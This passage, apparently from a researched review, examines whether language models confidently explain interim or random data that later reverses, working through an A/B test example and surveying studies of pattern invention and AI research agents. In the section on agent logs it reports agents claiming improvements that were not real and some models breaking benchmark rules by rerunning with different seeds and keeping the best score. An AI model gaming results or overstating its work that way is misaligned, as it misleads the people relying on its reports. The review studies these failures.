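# Do language models invent explanations for partial data that later reverses?

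## What the question asks, with an example of a result that reverses

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to requests. People increasingly give them data to interpret, often while an experiment is still running. A result read before all the planned data are in is called an interim result. Sometimes the data later come to favour the opposite conclusion, which is called a reversal. A model may give a confident causal narrative for the interim result, an account of why it came out as it did, and then give an equally confident one for the opposite result after the reversal. People would learn nothing from such explanations, because the model would have produced one for either result.

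Changing an answer when the data change is good practice, though, and is easy to confuse with inventing an explanation for partial data. A small numerical example helps show the difference.

### Two sign-up pages

A company tests two versions of its sign-up page. It sends each visitor to page A or page B at random and plans for 10,000 visitors on each. Someone looks at the results after the first 2,500.

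| | Visitors per page | Sign-ups on A | Sign-ups on B | Leader | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | 2,500 | 125 (5.0%) | 145 (5.8%) | B | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| Final | 10,000 | 530 (5.3%) | 500 (5.0%) | A | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Suppose page B has the shorter form. When B leads at the interim look, it is easy to say that a shorter form takes less effort, so more people finish it. When A leads at the end, it is just as easy to say that its longer form tells visitors more about the service, so they trust it and sign up. Both explanations rely on the length of the form, which did not change.

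Neither lead needed explaining. The z column divides each lead by the gap that luck typically produces between two equally good pages. At the interim look B led by 20 sign-ups and the typical gap was about 16, and 20 divided by 16 is 1.25. At the end A led by 30 and the typical gap was about 31. The p column turns this ratio into a probability. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) defines p as the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect (and the other assumptions of the test hold). Two identical pages would show a gap at least as large as the interim one about one time in five, and at least as large as the final one about one time in three.

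A p-value of 0.21 does not mean there is a 79% chance that B is better. Kohavi and colleagues point out that some commercial testing tools encourage this misreading by displaying one minus p as "confidence". Even people with advanced statistical training often misread p-values, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies.

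### How often a lead reverses by chance

The flip from B to A is unremarkable too. If the pages are equally good, the chance that the page leading after a share *t* of the data ends up behind is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \frac{\arccos\sqrt{t}}{\pi}$$

That comes to about 40% with a tenth of the data, 33% with a quarter, 25% with half, and still 10% with nine tenths.

The formula combines two results. The first is the correlation between the interim z and the final z, which tend to move together because the final count includes the early visitors. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides on clinical trials, gives this correlation as √*t*. The second is Sheppard's 1899 formula, which O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove with a picture in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. In the picture, two arrows start from one point, and the cosine of the angle between them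 equals the correlation. The two z-scores have opposite signs exactly when a randomly turned line through that point passes between the arrows, and the chance of that is the angle divided by 180 degrees. At a quarter of the data, the correlation is one half, the angle is 60 degrees, and the chance of opposite signs is a third.

These figures average over leads of every size, and bigger leads are less likely to reverse. If the pages are identical, B's lead, with its actual z of 1.25, has about a 23.5% chance of reversing. A real difference between the pages also lowers the average chance of a reversal, because the early and final results then both tend to favour the better page. For true gaps of roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points in this test (expected final z-scores of 1, 2 and 2.8), the chance of a reversal from the quarter mark falls from 33% to about 27%, 15% and 8%. The test would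 have about an 80% chance of detecting the largest of these gaps at the usual 5% threshold. With a gap that large, nearly all the remaining reversals are cases where the worse page leads early and the better page finishes ahead.

A third possible explanation is that the audience changed partway through. The later 7,500 visitors to each page produced 405 sign-ups on A and 355 on B, and the difference between the early gap and the late gap is borderline significant (z ≈ 2.0, p ≈ 0.045). This is the strongest pattern in the data, but it is still weak. Nobody would have looked for it if the lead had not flipped, and if the pages were identical, about one in fifteen flips at this point would come with a difference that large. The pattern might justify a follow-up test.

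An interim p below 0.05 would also have deserved some suspicion if the company had been checking repeatedly and planned to stop at the first good result. When there is no true difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.3% with two evenly spaced looks and 14.2% with five, instead of the nominal 5%, according to the University of Washington slides. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions while continuously monitoring a test. In the simulated survey experiments of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), checking after every ten respondents severely inflated false positives, while p-values designed for continuous monitoring kept them below 5%. AI agents that run their own experiments have the same problem when they misread noisy results.

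### How far the evidence should move a belief

Rational updating means changing a belief in the direction, and by the amount, that new evidence warrants. Bayes' rule supplies the amount. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write its odds form as

$$\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)}$$

The first ratio is the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence *e*, and the last is the odds afterwards. The middle ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor. The new data change the odds only through this ratio.

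The interim data favour "B is better by half a percentage point" over "there is no difference" by about 2 to 1, but the full data favour "no difference" by about 17 to 1. An analyst who leaned slightly towards B at the first look and has mostly dropped the idea by the end therefore had good reason to change their mind. But the full data give little support to the opposite claim, favouring "A is better by half a point" over "no difference" by only 1.3 to 1.

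The starting odds also matter. Kohavi and colleagues propose basing them on a company's past experiments, and the highest success rate they list is 33%. If B is the new design, the odds in its favour start at 1 to 2, rise to about even at the interim look and end near 1 to 34. They apply similar reasoning to a real test that a marketing website publicised as a 337% improvement with a p-value of 0.009. On one page, 3 of 82 visitors converted, and on the other, 12 of 75 did. A test that small had roughly a 3% chance of detecting a real improvement, and they put the risk that the result was false at 63%, even assuming the 33% success rate.

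How strong the evidence looks depends heavily on whether "no difference" is among the hypotheses. If an analyst compares only "B is better by half a point" with "A is better by half a point", the sign-up data favour B by 7 to 1 at the interim look and A by more than 20 to 1 at the end. Someone who asks only which page is better, and why, will find strong-looking support both times. The error is therefore being more confident than the data justify, and it can occur before the reversal, after it, or both.

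### Four responses to a reversal

An analyst, human or machine, who reads the sign-up test twice could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | After 2,500 visitors per page | After 10,000 visitors per page |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged reading, then revision | "B is slightly ahead, which could easily be chance." | "A is slightly ahead now. There is still no clear difference." |
| Confident story, then its confident opposite | "B wins because a short form takes less effort." | "A wins because a fuller form builds trust." |
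| Holding to the first story | "B wins because a short form takes less effort." | "B is the better page. The later visitors were unusual." |
| Open withdrawal | "B wins because a short form takes less effort." | "The short-form explanation was wrong to begin with. Neither page is clearly better." |

A model updates rationally throughout only if it hedges its first reading and then revises it. Models that tell two opposite stories are data-following, which means they take the latest data at face value and explain them, however strong or weak they are. Models that keep the old answer fail in the opposite way. A model that openly withdraws its first explanation also started with unearned confidence, but it at least warns the reader that the explanation failed. It would lose most of that credit if it went straight on to explain why A wins.

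The last answer alone cannot distinguish a careful analyst from someone who simply follows the data, because both can report that A is ahead. They differ only in how sure they are, whether they offer a cause, and how they interpreted the interim numbers.

If A had finished with 600 sign-ups to B's 500 (a z of about 3.1), the second answer's confidence that A is the better page would have been reasonable. Its confidence in the explanation about trust would still not have been reasonable, unless the pages differed only in form length and the company had measured trust separately.

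### Four kinds of reversal in research

Researchers have reversed results by adding data, editing data files, swapping labels and turning the question around. These methods test different abilities.

Studies that add data come closest to the sign-up test. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models evidence about a coin and then showed them new tosses. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses predicts heads with probability (*k*+1)/(*n*+2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. But after sixteen more tosses with only four heads, the prediction should drop to 0.30 for an observer who began with two tosses and only to 0.43 for one who began with forty. Li and colleagues call the amount of evidence behind a belief its weight, as distinct from what the belief currently predicts. Because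 the correct revision is known exactly, this kind of study can show whether a model revises its prediction too much or too little.

When researchers edit the data files, the model never sees the data change. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took questions about gene activity in single cells and made versions of the data files with the evidence for the answer left intact, removed or reversed. One way they reversed it was to move a gene's measured activity to another cell type, and they checked each edit with a statistic chosen in advance. The AI agent saw each version in a fresh session, so it had no earlier answer to defend or retract. Even so, agents often gave the answer that fit the original data. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) changes the true state of a simulated laboratory but keeps the instructions identical. There, conclusions followed the new state in 8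 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict. Both designs test whether a model's answer depends on the data, which it must before the model can revise well.

Swapping labels changes the names attached to the measurements but not the measurements themselves, like switching the headings "A" and "B" in the sign-up table. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) swapped two labels in a cancer dataset, one for single cells and one for cells found in clusters with tumour cells. Many models either relabelled the result to match the biology they expected or followed the data partway and then overgeneralised. Such a test sets the data against prior knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) showed small models examples with inverted labels, including film reviews with "positive" and "negative" exchanged. About half of the models' answers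 on the reviews matched the inverted labels. Guessing between two options would give the same result, so the models had neither learned the new rule nor kept to the old one.

The last method needs no data. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave 15 leading models pairs of comparison questions that could not both have the same answer, as with "Did A beat B?" and "Did B beat A?" The models often wrote reasoning that supported the answer they were already inclined to give. This is post-hoc rationalisation, which means producing reasons to fit a conclusion already reached or supplied. It bears on whether a model *can* argue either side, but does not show how a model behaves when evidence changes.

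No published study appears to have tested current models on the whole sequence, in which a model explains interim data, the result reverses, and the model explains the new result. The evidence comes mostly from studies of parts of the sequence. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), for instance, covers only the first step. It gave models null data, in which the relation they were asked about was absent, and they inferred causal links anyway. The studies also use different models and tasks, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied to estimate how often a model would go through the full sequence.

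## Patterns and causes found in random data

A model that explains an interim lead too readily will probably also explain pure noise. Noise is easier to study than an interim result because researchers can create it by drawing random numbers or shuffling a real dataset, so they know there is no cause to find.

### Rules for random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to describe the regularity in each of 724 number series in one sentence. (The title refers to Francis Bacon's "idols of the tribe", the human habit of seeing more order in the world than there is.) Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one. A hundred series were random numbers between 1 and 99, and another hundred were random but always rising.

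The models saw only five numbers from each series. A rule is too easy to find with four or fewer, because a cubic curve can fit any four numbers, and the randomness becomes more obvious with six or more.

All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the random series they averaged 26.8% success, with OpenAI's o3 at 52% and Meta's Llama 3.3 at 0%. An answer counted as a success if it called the series random or gave any rule consistent with the five numbers. For example, o3 explained 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 as two interleaved series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. This rule fits, but choosing its two starting numbers and two step sizes uses up four of the five numbers, which leaves only one to test it.

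A rule like that is still an explanation of noise, like the story about the shorter sign-up form. The share of answers that called the series random is therefore the better measure here, and it averaged only 12.8%.

Most answers did not fit the numbers. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This correctly turns 54 into 74 but then turns 74 into 18 instead of 24. GPT-4.1 explained 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24, which fails at the fourth number. Other proposals from o3 and o4-mini used atomic numbers, tarot cards, the Bible and telephone country codes.

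The scores come from o3 itself, which judged all 3,620 answers. In a trial on 21 answers, o3 chose the same category as the researchers 17 times and disagreed with them only once about whether an answer was acceptable. It also judged its own answers harshly, accepting only 24 of the 72 rules it had offered for the random series. It had called the other 28 series random.

Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that o3 asserted patterns it could recognise as wrong. The judge's instructions stated how each series had been made, which gave it an advantage. But checking a rule against five numbers takes only arithmetic, so o3 could probably have caught many of these errors before answering.

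### When "random" is an allowed answer

Asking a model to "explain the regularity" implies that there is one. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with an extra sentence that allowed the models to call a series random if they found no significant regularity. On average, the models then called 75.8% of the random series random, up from 12.8%.

| Model | Called it random, original request | Wrong rule, original request | Called it random, "random" allowed | Wrong rule, "random" allowed |
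|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 92% | 83% | 17% |
| o3 | 28% | 48% | 87% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 57% | 93% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 69% | 30% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 100% | 86% | 14% |
| Average | 12.8% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 22.0% |

Four of the five models invented most of their rules because of how the request was worded. The effect was clearest in Llama 3.3, which never called a random series random until the request allowed that answer, and then did so 86% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

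The extra sentence permitting "random" as an answer did not reduce success on the fully regular series, where it stayed the same or rose slightly. But it did make "random" a more common answer for series that nearly followed a rule. In one group, the gaps between numbers grew steadily except that a single number was off by one, as in 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 (where the 8 should be a 7). No model called any of these series random under the original request. With the extra sentence, o3 called 33% of them random and o4-mini 59%.

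The scoring counted these answers as successes, but they missed a real pattern. Most real data contain some signal and some error, so letting a model answer "random" could also cause a user to miss a true finding.

Two years earlier, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues had given models a similar option in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (2023). They asked models to name the function that a set of genes had in common and rate their confidence, or to answer "System of unrelated proteins" if their confidence was zero. GPT-4 gave that answer for 87% of randomly drawn sets, and it named a function with medium or high confidence for 98% of real sets. A standard statistical method found nothing significant in 85% of the random sets. But Gemini Pro and Mixtral were often confident about random sets despite having the same option. Being allowed to answer that the genes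 are unrelated seems to help some models a lot and others very little.

Someone who asks "Why is page B winning?" presupposes a pattern, as does someone who asks a model to "explain the regularity". The model's confident explanation may therefore reflect the question more than its reading of the data. A fairer test would be to ask, "Is either page really ahead, and if so, why?"

### A drug that makes no difference

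Number series have rules but no causes. To study imagined causes, psychologists show people a series of cases in which a possible cause and an outcome are unrelated, and then ask how strongly the cause produces the outcome. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* gives this example:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

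The usual measure of the relation is the difference between the two recovery rates:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{pill}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no pill}) = 0.4 - 0.4 = 0$$

Psychologists call a difference of zero a null contingency. The 40 recoveries among people who took the pill are not evidence that it works, because just as many people recovered without it.

The researchers generated 1,000 sets of patient records in which the treatment had no effect on the outcome, each covering 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models from 2024 to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), replying with only a number. The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers treat any rating above zero as a sign of the illusion that the treatment works.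 GPT-4o-Mini never answered zero, while Claude did so 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5% of the time.

Zero is a very strict standard, because a few dozen records cannot prove that a treatment has no effect. Prior knowledge also justifies a rating above zero for one of the treatments, paracetamol for fever. But it cannot explain the results as a whole, because ratings for invented treatments, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn", were no lower and if anything slightly higher.

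The format might explain some of the ratings above zero. The researchers note that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would push every rating above zero. A model might also report the recovery rate when asked about effectiveness. In the one list of records that the researchers print, half of the patients who took the medicine recovered, so a model that reported this rate would answer 50, which means "quite effective" on the scale. The models also had to compare two rates across as many as 100 records without writing out any working.

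The study also included no treatments that worked, so it cannot distinguish a model that answers 50 whatever the data show from one that answers 50 for a useless drug and 90 for a good one. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, describes a related problem in testing models that read price charts. In real market data, a chart's trend and its finer details usually go together. Wang proves that when they are tied closely enough, no score on such data can separate a model that uses the details from one that just extends the trend. Wang therefore planted details in synthetic charts and checked whether the models' answers changed. The models either ignored the details or moved their answers in the opposite direction to the one the charting rules implied.

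Models did rather better when they could use words. The wider, 2024 version of *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* had the same three models write news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations. Headlines such as "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast" claim a cause. In the role of a journalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed a cause, with or without a hedge, in 17.5% of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and GPT-4o-Mini in 35.4%. An earlier study found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. Most of the models' headlines therefore avoided the error. The absurdity of the correlations may have helped, and the story about the shorter sign-up form is not absurd in that way.

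### Two groups with equally good records

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, which also compares models with people. The researchers recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and sampled 100 answers per task from each of nine models. The newest model was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

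In the community task, participants read 39 statements about animals from two groups and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad, and the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad, so the ratio of good to bad was the same in both. The investment task had the same structure, with 16 positive and 8 negative statements about one company and 8 positive and 4 negative about the other. In the third task, participants read two stories about suspicious coincidences and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the events were connected.

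Mai and colleagues score each task with a number *D*, the response minus the response that the evidence supports. For the two choices, *D* is the share of answers favouring the larger group or company, minus one half. For the stories, it is the average rating minus 4, because 4 is labelled "uncertain" on the scale. A positive *D* is meant to show that the participant saw a relation that the evidence did not support.

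| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Average connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
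| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

The models' average *D* was 0.35 for the groups, 0.19 for the companies and 1.37 for the stories, compared with 0.04, 0.10 and 0.34 for people. Mai and colleagues conclude that illusory pattern perception is stronger in models than in people.

For the two choices, this conclusion depends on one half being the right baseline, and I-don't-mind is not the only reasonable response to equal ratios. Suppose an observer starts by treating every rate of good behaviour as equally likely. The formula for the ideal observer of a coin, (*k*+1)/(*n*+2), then gives these expected rates for the two groups:

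$$\frac{18+1}{26+2} = \frac{19}{28} \approx 0.679 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9+1}{13+2} = \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.667$$

The estimate for the larger group is slightly higher, because more evidence has moved it further from the starting point of one half. An observer who had to choose would pick the larger group every time. This rational choice would give a *D* of 0.5, the highest possible score for illusion and higher than any model's.

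The comparison with people has a related problem, because a hundred answers from one model all come from a single set of preferences, whereas a hundred people each have their own. A model that consistently acts on a slight preference will have a large *D*. So *D* measures how reliably a participant picks the larger group, but not how much better the participant thinks that group is.

Mai and colleagues partly answered the first objection with a variation on four of the models. The larger group now had the worse record, with 16 good acts and 8 bad, while the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad. The formula gives the smaller group the higher value, 0.667 to 0.654, but the models chose it only 22% to 35% of the time. When the groups were the same size, the models usually favoured the one with the better record, so the sheer number of good acts probably influenced them.

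This still does not prove that the participants were wrong. An observer who started out more firmly expecting about half of each group's acts to be good, as if they had already seen three good and three bad acts from each, would again prefer the larger group, though only by 0.633 to 0.632. A cautious person might choose the larger group because there is more evidence about it. The instructions also asked for a "general impression" and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

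Mai and colleagues sorted the explanations from three of the models and found that many only listed good points, as in 45% of Llama's in the investment task. Some replies invented traits for the animals, for example that Group A might be "known for being very social". Such reasons could be post-hoc rationalisation, so they may not show how the model chose, but they are examples of a model supplying a story that the data do not contain.

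### Suspicious coincidences

The task with the two stories avoids the problem of group size and is closer to causal narrative. In one story, emails between your boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before you learn you will not get a promotion. In the other, the families of three rival construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices.

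The baseline of 4 is questionable here. "Uncertain" could mean that a connection is as likely as not, or that the reader has no idea. The stories also give readers reason to suspect a connection. For example, three competitors who meet and then all raise their prices may well have made a deal, and a reader who thinks so should answer 5 or more. People's average rating was also above 4.

A second set of ratings helps judge the models without relying on the midpoint. Mai and colleagues rewrote the stories for four models, once with evidence against a connection (the promotion decision came before the emails) and once with direct evidence for one (records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision).

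| | Evidence against | Original story | Direct evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models responded to the evidence, which the drug study could not establish for its models. But GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Llama placed a mere coincidence about four fifths of the way from contrary evidence to near-proof, which is hard to defend even for a suspicious reader. Qwen placed it just under halfway.

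Because two stories are a small sample, Mai and colleagues added eight more, on topics such as scholarships, leases and insurance claims. Across all ten, the four models averaged between 4.54 (Qwen) and 6.17 (GPT-5.2), still above the midpoint. The new stories show that the result does not depend on two particular texts. But they have much the same plot as the promotion story, in which someone makes private contact shortly before a decision, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of coincidence, such as a lead in a half-finished experiment.

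Qwen's lower ratings fit a pattern described in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how models identify causes in text. The survey reports that models generally tend to infer causes where none exist, but that Qwen models often make the opposite error and answer that the information is insufficient even when the text contains enough evidence for a cause. A low rating for a coincidence is therefore a good sign only if the same model also identifies a real cause, as Qwen did in the version with direct evidence.

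### Changing the models' internal features

Mai and colleagues also looked for the source of these answers inside three small open models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run each task with the original prompt, and again with a reminder to compare proportions or to consider alternative explanations.
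2. Measure how much the reminder changes the activity of each feature.
3. Pick the ten features that change most.
4. Give the model the original prompt without the reminder, and add a scaled version of those ten changes to its internal activity while it writes.

This moved the answers towards the baselines. The rate at which the models chose the smaller group rose from 17% to 35% for Llama, from 11% to 32% for Gemma, and from 28% to 57% for the version of DeepSeek-R1. Their connection ratings fell from 5.94 to 4.48 for Llama, from 5.12 to 4.04 for Gemma, and from 4.14 to 3.80 for the version of DeepSeek-R1, whose rating was already near the midpoint.

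The controls, which the researchers ran only on Llama, make the result less specific than it looks. Adding a random vector of the same size did almost nothing, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. But moving ten randomly chosen features, each in the direction the reminder had moved it, raised the choice of the smaller group to 29%, two thirds of the full effect. For the stories, it produced a bit under half of the full effect. Reversing the ten main changes left the answers about the same and made 37 of 100 replies unusable, although it should have strengthened the illusion if those features drive it.

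The feature labels also call for caution. According to Mai and colleagues, the reminder made the models rely more on "analytical" features and less on the details of the stories. GPT-4o suggested the labels, and human experts made the final choice. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated methods could produce apparently meaningful explanations of features even from untrained networks with random weights. The reminder for the stories also explicitly asks for analysis, so more activity in features related to analysis is not very surprising. The experiment shows that researchers can weaken the tendency without retraining the model, but it is much weaker evidence that they have found its cause.

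### Newer models and questions that expect a cause

All the models in the number-series experiment date from April 2025 or earlier, and those in the drug study date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test on models released in 2026. Newer models might well do better on the number series, since reasoning models made fewer errors than other models under the original request. That improvement is uncertain, though, because GPT-5.2 rated the coincidence stories much higher than GPT-3.5 did.

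*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) provides the closest evidence on 2026 models. Okumura tested two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on data that did not justify a causal claim, though the data were not null. In one scenario, companies that had adopted AI had cut their labour costs by 15% on average, but they also differed from other companies in size and industry. The models saw six such scenarios, each with two prompts. One prompt asked for an academic examination of causal relationships in the data, and the other asked for advice on a management decision. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another factor that could explain the result.

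The four models were cautious in 92% to 100% of their answers to the academic prompt, but in 7% to 18% of those to the request for advice. Part of this gap arises because the academic prompt mentions causal relationships, which hints at the problem.

One of the requests for advice allows a fairer comparison because it asked "How should we judge this?" without mentioning causes or assuming that the company would go ahead. Of the 40 answers to it, 34 were cautious, compared with only 1 of 200 answers to the other five requests, which took a course of action for granted, for instance by asking how to present the proposal at a meeting. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and only one scenario was neutral, so something else about that scenario could explain the difference. But the models' answers about the number series also depended heavily on whether the request assumed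 that there was something to explain.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of them without first seeing the model's scores and agreed with 90% of those scores, though all 50 answers were from Claude Opus 4.7.

After each piece of advice, Okumura asked the model to "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Gemini then gave cautious answers 73% of the time, and the other models did so between 93% and 100% of the time. The models could evidently identify the problems with the data but had left them out of their initial advice. However, the follow-up request hints at the problem, and managers would be most likely to send it if they already suspected that the data did not show a cause.

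## Early and noisy results treated as findings

Researchers write number series and coincidence stories as puzzles for models, but much of the data that models now interpret comes from their own work as agents, when they run code, read the output and decide what to try next. An agent that misreads a noisy result can build its next experiment on the mistake.

An analyst who checks the sign-up test partway through could overclaim by announcing that B is better, or that its shorter form is the reason. The second claim would lack support even if B were better. Most studies of agents measure only whether they overclaim that an effect exists, because a rerun or a shuffled dataset can show that the effect was never there, while a cause is much harder to check.

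### Improvements that agents claimed

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) examined the logs of 119 agent runs on 12 research tasks from three existing benchmarks. In 91 runs, an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model's performance on a given test. In another 20, an agent optimised a chip design for a grader it could not see (Chip-Bench). In the other eight, an agent tried to beat the record time for training a small language model (the nanoGPT speedrun).

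An agent's verdict is what it wrote about an experiment after reading the result, for example that a change had helped. A second language model read each log five steps at a time and quoted the passages in which the agent acted or stated a belief. A program discarded any quotation that did not match the log exactly. Where a judgement needed more context, such as whether an experiment tested a particular belief, the second model answered three times and the majority answer counted. Scoring a log again changed the scores by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method is consistent, though not necessarily accurate. The researchers compared it with outside labels only for cheating, where it flagged 10 of the 11 runs that a benchmark's auditors had caught.

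Agents gave a verdict they never withdrew for 85% of speedrun experiments but only 24% of Chip-Bench experiments. Both benchmarks logged the actual results of many experiments, so Shi and colleagues could check the agents' interpretations of 310 speedrun and 150 Chip-Bench experiments.

| What the agent concluded | Speedrun: really improved | Speedrun: agent built on it | Chip-Bench: really improved | Chip-Bench: agent built on it |
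|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change helped | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| The change did not help | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Nothing (the agent gave no verdict) | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

Only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed on the speedrun were real, and only 29% on Chip-Bench. The speedrun verdicts were still informative, because an experiment that the agent called an improvement was about sixteen times as likely to be one as an experiment it dismissed. The Chip-Bench verdicts look almost uninformative, since experiments that agents said nothing about were real improvements just as often as those they called improvements. This comparison is rough, because if agents gave verdicts on about a quarter of these 150 experiments too, fewer than 40 had one.

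Speedrun agents also acted on their conclusions. Of their 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a win that was not real. Chip-Bench agents built on half or slightly more of their results, regardless of what they had concluded about each one.

All of these figures concern whether a change helped. They do not cover the agents' accounts of why it helped.

### Why so few of the improvements were real

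On the speedrun, rerunning the same configuration changed the loss (a measure of the trained model's prediction errors) by more than most configuration changes did. Suppose a change truly improves the loss by half the standard deviation between reruns. If the agent runs each version once, the better version will have the lower loss only about 64% of the time, and an equally harmful change would look like an improvement about 36% of the time. The agent would need about 63 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

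Shi and colleagues give this explanation only for the speedrun. On Chip-Bench, the hidden grader may matter more, because agents had to judge their designs by their own measurements.

The definition of "real" also lowers the percentages. An improvement counted as real only if it beat the best result in the run so far. An agent that modified an older, weaker version and beat that version could truthfully claim an improvement and still be counted as wrong. Beating the best result also gets harder as a run goes on. Among 50 experiments of identical quality, the chance of being the best so far falls from one in ten for the tenth experiment to one in fifty for the last. Luck alone would produce three or four new bests after the first experiment. So the 84% of speedrun claims that failed this standard are not all mistakes, and some of the 16% that met it may have been luck.

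Some agents handled the noise well. A training run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices. According to Prime Intellect, the company behind the speedrun benchmark, repeating a run with the same seed still changes the loss, but much less than changing the seed does. Several agents worked this out without being told and reorganised their tests around it, since comparing two recipes on the same seed reveals smaller differences with the same compute. A recipe that wins on one seed may still lose on others, so this method only reduces the problem.

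Other agents took advantage of noise. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules of the ten-hour training tasks, but in three of their four violations they reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best-scoring run.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes how such errors build up when agents revise a piece of work over many rounds, keeping the versions that score well on a validation test. Single choices between versions were no better than chance at identifying improvements, and the gains that agents recorded mostly reflected noise. The final results of separate runs of one method differed as much as those of the published methods that researchers try to rank. The experiment shows that an agent can accumulate errors over many rounds without writing an overconfident sentence. It does not show what a model would have written about a supposed improvement,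 because versions were selected by score.

### The same questions on real and shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used null data to avoid the difficulty of defining a real improvement. They gave OpenAI's coding agent GPT-5.2-Codex 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed the data and gave an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), with an explanation. The researchers made a null version of each dataset by shuffling every column independently, which breaks the links between the variables.

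The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its real form and 100 times in shuffled form. Across these runs, the researchers also made changes that should not sway a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic labels, or telling the agent which answer to expect.

They then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. A program randomly draws 100 answers from the 100 given on the real data, allowing repeats, and averages them. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or below.

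The second check compares the answers on real data with those on shuffled data, using the overlap coefficient:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

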